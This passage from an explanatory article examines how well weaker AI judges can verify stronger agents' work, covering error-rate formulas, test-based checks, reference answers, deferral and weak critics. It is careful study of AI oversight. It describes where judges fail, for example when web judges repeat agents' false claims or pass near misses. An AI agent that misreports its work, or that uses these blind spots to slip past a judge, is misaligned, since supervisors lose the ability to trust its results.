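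A stronger agent can still leave the supervisor better off. If the success rate rises from 30% to 90% while the false acceptance rate rises from 15% to 40%, the share of accepted results that are correct rises from 70% to 95%. The number of wrong results accepted per 100 attempts falls from about 10 to 4. But people tend to give stronger agents harder tasks. If harder tasks bring the success rate back down to 30%, most of the results the judge accepts are wrong.

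By the same formula, the judge reaches 95% precision only if the agent already succeeds 78% of the time when a pass multiplies the odds of success by 5.3, or 90% of the time when a pass only doubles them. In the second case, a pass adds little because the agent is already reliable.

A supervisor who wants to use the formula needs current error rates. Suppose the supervisor doesn't know the agent's success rate and estimates it from q, the share of attempts that the judge passes. Since q = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a,

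p = (q − a) / (1 − r − a).

Suppose a new version of the agent still succeeds 30% of the time, but the judge now passes 40% of its wrong attempts instead of 15%. The judge then passes 52% of all attempts. A supervisor still using the old error rates would calculate a success rate of (0.52 − 0.15)/(0.80 − 0.15), or 57%, nearly twice the true 30%.

Li found that this happens in practice. Correcting the judges' scores for a new agent with error rates measured on its predecessor made the comparison between the two versions less accurate in 59 of 60 cases and raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Li recommends checking a random sample of tasks by other means for both versions, with about 40 tasks as a rough minimum.

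### Help that makes up for weakness

Test results can make a weak judge reliable, provided the tests are good. When Guo and colleagues added the results of SWE-bench's own tests to the evidence, Llama 3.1 rejected 98% of the wrong attempts and none of the correct ones, and GPT-4.1 made no mistakes. Test results could not help more than they did here, because the same tests defined which attempts were correct and the judges only had to read the result. Even then, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 47% of the correct attempts. In another set of patches, small judges sometimes wrote that the tests had failed when the evidence showed a pass. If a test result is enough to decide whether an attempt is correct, a script should apply it directly.

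Tests written by a model helped much less. Guo and colleagues had a model write a test for each patch and kept the test only if it failed on the old code. Patches that failed their test were wrong 82% of the time. Patches that passed were correct 30% of the time, about the same rate as among all patches that changed any code, so passing was almost no evidence that a patch was correct. Automatic checks decided 36 of 121 attempts, and Llama 3.1 judged the remaining 85. The combined system rejected 76% of the wrong attempts and 66% of the correct ones.

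A reference answer can also help a small judge. JudgeBench consists of pairs of answers in which one is right and the other wrong. Kev-4B picked the right one 67% of the time on its own and 88% with a reference answer written by GPT-5.6. But a stronger model had to solve the problem first, so this saves effort only if the judge has many answers to the same question to check. A reference can also make a judge less accurate when several answers are acceptable. On one set of instruction-following tasks, where Kev-4B had to choose the best of four responses, it was right 28% of the time with a reference and 50% with a checklist.

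Access to the environment state reduced both kinds of error in VAGEN, but VAGEN ran on the same model as the agent. A weaker judge may fail to find the right menu or may misread what it finds. Giving a weak judge a short, script-generated list of what changed is therefore safer than letting it operate the computer.

Letting a judge answer "uncertain" helps if its uncertainty predicts its errors and a better judge can take over. Subramanian had small, fast judges choose between pairs of responses and send the cases where they were least confident to Opus 5.5. When a judge called Jev sent 10% of its cases, accuracy was 90.7%, close to the 91.7% of Opus 5.5 alone. Kev-4B had to send about 80% to get within a point of Opus 5.5, because its confidence was a worse predictor of its mistakes. In the combined system of Guo and colleagues, Llama 3.1 could also answer "uncertain", but it did so for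 only 13 of its 85 attempts and accounted for 19 of the system's 21 false rejections.

### Help that makes little difference

Giving a weak judge more to read doesn't reliably help. Each of the six judges that Guo and colleagues tested had a better balance of errors with some other input than with the full trajectory. When the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder read full trajectories, it caught only 17% of the incomplete patches. Asking a judge several times and taking a majority vote did not consistently help either.

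*AgentHorizon* (2026) reports a similar result for long desktop tasks. Judges could go back to any screenshot or action but were still unreliable. The benchmark pairs trajectories with instructions they either fulfil or narrowly miss. When Qwen 3.6 27B saw the trajectories without any instruction, it called 98.9% of both kinds successful. A near miss therefore looks like finished work, and a judge can catch it only by comparing its details with the instruction.

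Hiding the agent's account of its work from the judge didn't help in Li's tests. Web judges often repeated an agent's false claims, so Li expected coding judges to pass more wrong patches if they saw the agent's closing message. In a randomized comparison, the message changed the false acceptance rate by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, which could easily be chance. These judges always had the patch to read, whereas a web judge may have little besides the agent's account.

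### Criticism without a verdict

A weak model may be able to help a stronger one without deciding whether its work is correct. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a strong model answer a question, a weak model criticize the answer, and the strong model revise it. The critic could point out a missing condition or an unchecked case without knowing the solution.

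| Questions | Strong model and weak critic | First answer correct | Revised answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion) | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | Phi-4, Phi-4-mini | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-1.7B | 71.7% | 75.0% |

The gain on AIME amounts to two of 60 problems. The gain on IFEval is large, but the researchers did not test how much the strong model would have improved by revising without criticism. Another of their tests suggests that revision itself accounts for much of the IFEval gain. They looked for a criticism that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one and applied it to 16 first answers. On 88% of the IFEval questions, at least one of the 16 revised answers was right, compared with 91% with ordinary criticism and 78% with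 no revision. On GPQA, the same kind of misleading criticism eliminated the benefit, so the content of the criticism mattered there.

The gains with 16 attempts also help only if someone can recognize the right answer among them. On GPQA, criticism raised the share of questions with at least one right answer from 84% to 90%, but a user who takes a single answer gains only 1.5 points. Jin and colleagues also improved strong models by training them on the criticism, but they kept a criticism only if it led to a correct answer. The method therefore still needed a reliable way to check the work, even though the weak model did not have to judge it.

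None of these tests involved agents. For the airline refund, a weak critic's question about whether the money is going to the original card could be useful, if it comes before the agent sends the payment. A critic could also report flaws to a weak judge, as Christiano suggested, if the judge can confirm them. Guo and colleagues tested part of this idea with 15 patches from which they had removed a necessary piece of logic. Llama 3.1 rejected only 7% of these patches on its own, but all of them when given a description of what was missing. Yet on real patches, where some of the reported omissions were false alarms, the same model rejected three quarters of the correct patches, apparently because it accepted the reports without confirming them.
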